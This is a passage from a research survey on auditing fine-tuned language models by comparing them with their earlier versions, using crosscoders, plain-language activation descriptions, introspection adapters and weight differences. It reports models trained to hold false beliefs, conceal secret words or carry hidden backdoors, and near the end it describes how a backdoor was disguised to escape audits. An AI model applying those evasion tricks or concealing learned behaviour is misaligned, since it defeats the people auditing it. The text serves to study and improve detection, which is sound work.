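The sum leaves out the fifth of the features reserved for what the models share. In the example, the old feature is the same in both models and vanishes from the difference, so the new feature accounts for all the second error. The method also uses text on which the versions are likely to differ. The earlier version answers 100,000 prompts, the later one answers another 100,000, and both then process all the answers.

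They tested this on ten models by steering with the three features with the highest R in each. They found a feature tied to the training in all ten, while older crosscoders revealed one in at most six. For the cake facts, one feature activated on words such as "baking", "temperature" and "450". When they added its vector to the original model's activations, the model's output affirmed that professional bakers recommend 450°F.

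Some of this success depends on already knowing the answer, since only someone who had heard of the false claim would ask about 450°F. By default, Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on text that included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would not have, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. In a fairer comparison, a grading model was given no information about the training, only the texts that most activated a feature and two steered answers. Its guesses scored about as well as the Activation Difference Lens for false facts and harmful advice, but worse for the cat-loving model.

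They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama. For the features not reserved as shared, every value of R they report was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. But identical copies have no differences to misinterpret. A copy trained further on harmless text would be a harder test, because it would have real differences that don't matter to the auditor.

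A crosscoder can also line up several stages of one training run. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for models learning to match a verb to its subject, as in "the women say". Pythia-1B chose the right verb about half the time after 128 million tokens of training, no better than guessing, and more than 90 per cent of the time after 4 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for the right verb, and then computed

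share at a checkpoint = |effect at that checkpoint| / (sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared).

After 1 billion tokens, many of the important features detected particular strings, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for prepositions had a share of 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.99 at 286 billion. It became important only after accuracy had levelled off, so a tester who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

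In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, some early features were specific to one language and were later replaced by features shared across languages, including one for "boss", "jefe" and "chef". Bayazit and colleagues named the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which is partly a matter of judgement, and they could not make sense of many early features.

### Descriptions in plain language

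All of these methods leave someone to interpret lists of words or examples. A natural language autoencoder writes a description instead. It has two parts: one turns an activation z into a short text, and the other reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation as ẑ. Training rewards the pair with

−2 (1 − cos(z, ẑ))

which is 0 for a perfect match and −2 if ẑ is at right angles to z. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, the reward is −0.4. The text has to carry information about the activation, because the second part sees nothing else.

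In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder trained on single activations could also describe the difference between two. They began with analogies inside one model. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the autoencoder's description included "queen". Over about 30,000 analogies, the descriptions included the right word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

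They then compared each of four models with twenty versions of it, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The prompts never mentioned the word. For most words, there was a position in the prompt where at least one of four descriptions of the difference between the original and the trained version included the word. The clearest descriptions often came from positions before the user's message. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor doesn't have to think of a clever question to reveal the word.

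To check whether the autoencoder is biased toward certain words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions of each model contained the other models' secret words. Most words came up mainly for the right model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up for all of them, which inflates the results for those two words.

Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma 3 12B. For seven secret words that were not in this training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent in Qwen and from 5.9 to 10 per cent in Gemma. In Qwen, the shares for wrong words mostly stayed below 2 per cent.

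Broad habits were harder to describe than single words. The next table gives grades from 1 to 5 for the three models trained on harmful advice. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Method | Money | Medicine | Extreme sports | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
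| Language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Five questions to each version | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

A fluent description can be harder to use than the single word "stocks". The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent that read them mistook the repeated genre labels for the main finding.

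### Asking the model itself

Another approach is to ask the later version what has changed. Gemma could describe some of its new words without being trained to, but a model may know less about changes that nobody intended. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied one such change, a shift in a model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

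They collected 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes and put online. They ran these versions and the originals on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had another model score each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). They then compared each version's average score in each category with the original's to see whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

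They then trained an introspection adapter, a small module added to a fine-tuned model so that the model answers questions about how fine-tuning changed it. Earlier adapters had learned to report behaviours that researchers had planted. An ordinary adapter receives only the input to each layer, while the new one separately receives the output of the original weights and the change that fine-tuning makes to that output. The table shows how often each method gave the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier), with Qwen first and Gemma second.

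| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the commonest answer in training | 65%, 54% | 44%, 45% | 48%, 51% |
| The fine-tuned model without an adapter | 13%, 29% | 27%, 23% | 22%, 32% |
| Probe on the same model's activations | 66%, 51% | 65%, 65% | 45%, 47% |
| Ordinary adapter | 72%, 53% | 62%, 61% | 47%, 44% |
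| New adapter | 73%, 61% | 67%, 61% | 56%, 52% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would get a third right. The new adapter did better in every test than always giving the most common answer, but in the hardest test the margin was only eight points for Qwen and one for Gemma. Accuracy overstates the performance of a method that mostly gives the most common answer, so Yoshida and colleagues also computed a score that counts the three answers equally. On this score, the new adapter got 26 for Gemma in the hardest test, below the 31 for random guessing.

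The probe did about as well as the adapters with familiar models, so a correct answer doesn't require the model to have special access to itself. But an adapter can also write a report of what changed, and these reports were better than the ones the same models wrote without an adapter. The evidence is thin, because only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set. A company with the time to run the 1,523 requests would learn the answer directly, so the adapter is most useful for helping decide which of many models to test first.

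### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the models in these experiments were trained almost entirely on data about one subject. Minder and colleagues argue that this makes it unrealistically easy to find out what they learned. In one test, they compared a chat model that had learned false facts with the base model, which had no chat training. The difference between the two now included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, yet the agents identified the false facts about as well as before. Their method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training on its own, and a real company's update would usually resemble chat training more than training on a single subject.

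They made the test more realistic by adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents. Even one sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. When web text and synthetic documents were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their standard recipe, so some of the most convincing implanted beliefs may be among the hardest to find this way.

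Adding web text could also make the model learn the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, one web-text sample for every ten documents reduced the trace to the level of an untrained model, but the model also believed the false facts less. Belief fell much less in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, and some relevant words remained readable in Qwen even with two samples for every document. If the trace fades because the model has learned less, the setup hasn't become more realistic, so researchers need to measure belief each time they dilute the data.

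Diff Mining worked better than the Activation Difference Lens when the training documents were diluted with web text. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B with the cake facts. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, up to two parts web text to one part documents, and agents that used it got better grades. But they used a version of the Activation Difference Lens that translates activations with a simpler technique, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the repeated-word prompt. The size of Diff Mining's advantage is therefore uncertain. Kocher and colleagues also tested dilution in only one model and on one subject.

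Dilution with web text also adds changes of its own. In many cases, it raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suspect that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor who saw those scores might investigate the wrong thing.

### Changes that someone wants to hide

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the audit. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They gave Qwen3.5-4B several backdoors, such as one that steered its answers to a chosen topic, and ranked words by how strongly each method pointed to them. When nobody had disguised the backdoor, Diff Mining was as good as any method they tried.

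They then penalized the model during fine-tuning whenever its predictions on prompts without the trigger differed from the original model's. This pushed the telltale words far down the lists produced by Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, which both depend on fine-tuning leaving a trace in ordinary text.

A third kind of method compares the weights, and it works without any trace in ordinary text. It subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones, finds the directions that the change writes most strongly into the activations, and translates these into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words from the best version included one that named the backdoor. Six of the 12 settings used the penalty.

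But weights can also be disguised. Reordering the units inside a layer, with matching changes to the weights on either side, makes the weight tables look different throughout without changing the model's answers. This hid the backdoor from the weight methods but not from the other two. An auditor who used both kinds of method would be harder to fool, though an opponent could try both tricks at once.

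Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one, a method had ranked the trigger near the top, but it did so for the control too, where the trigger did nothing. The ranking therefore showed only that the trigger was in the training data.

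### What a clean result supports

Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has learned something it shouldn't have, runs one of these methods and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on d, the chance that the method would have found the problem if there was one. If the method never raises false alarms, the chance that something is still there is

0.1 (1 − d) / [0.1 (1 − d) + 0.9].

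| Chance of finding a real problem (d) | Chance that one remains after a clean result |
| --- | --- |
| 91% | 1% |
| 33% | 7% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

The first row uses the success rate of the agents with activation differences on narrowly trained models, and the second uses the share of the 52 hidden beliefs that Diff Mining surfaced. The third is a guess for a well-disguised backdoor, where a clean result hardly changes anything.

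The auditor can estimate d by teaching the earlier version a harmless invented fact, in a similar mixture of data, and checking whether the method finds it. If the method misses the fact when one document in a thousand teaches it, then finding nothing in the downloaded model is only weak evidence against a lesson that small. If the method finds the fact every time, then finding nothing in the downloaded model is good evidence against a lesson of that size, taught in that way, by someone who wasn't trying to hide it.
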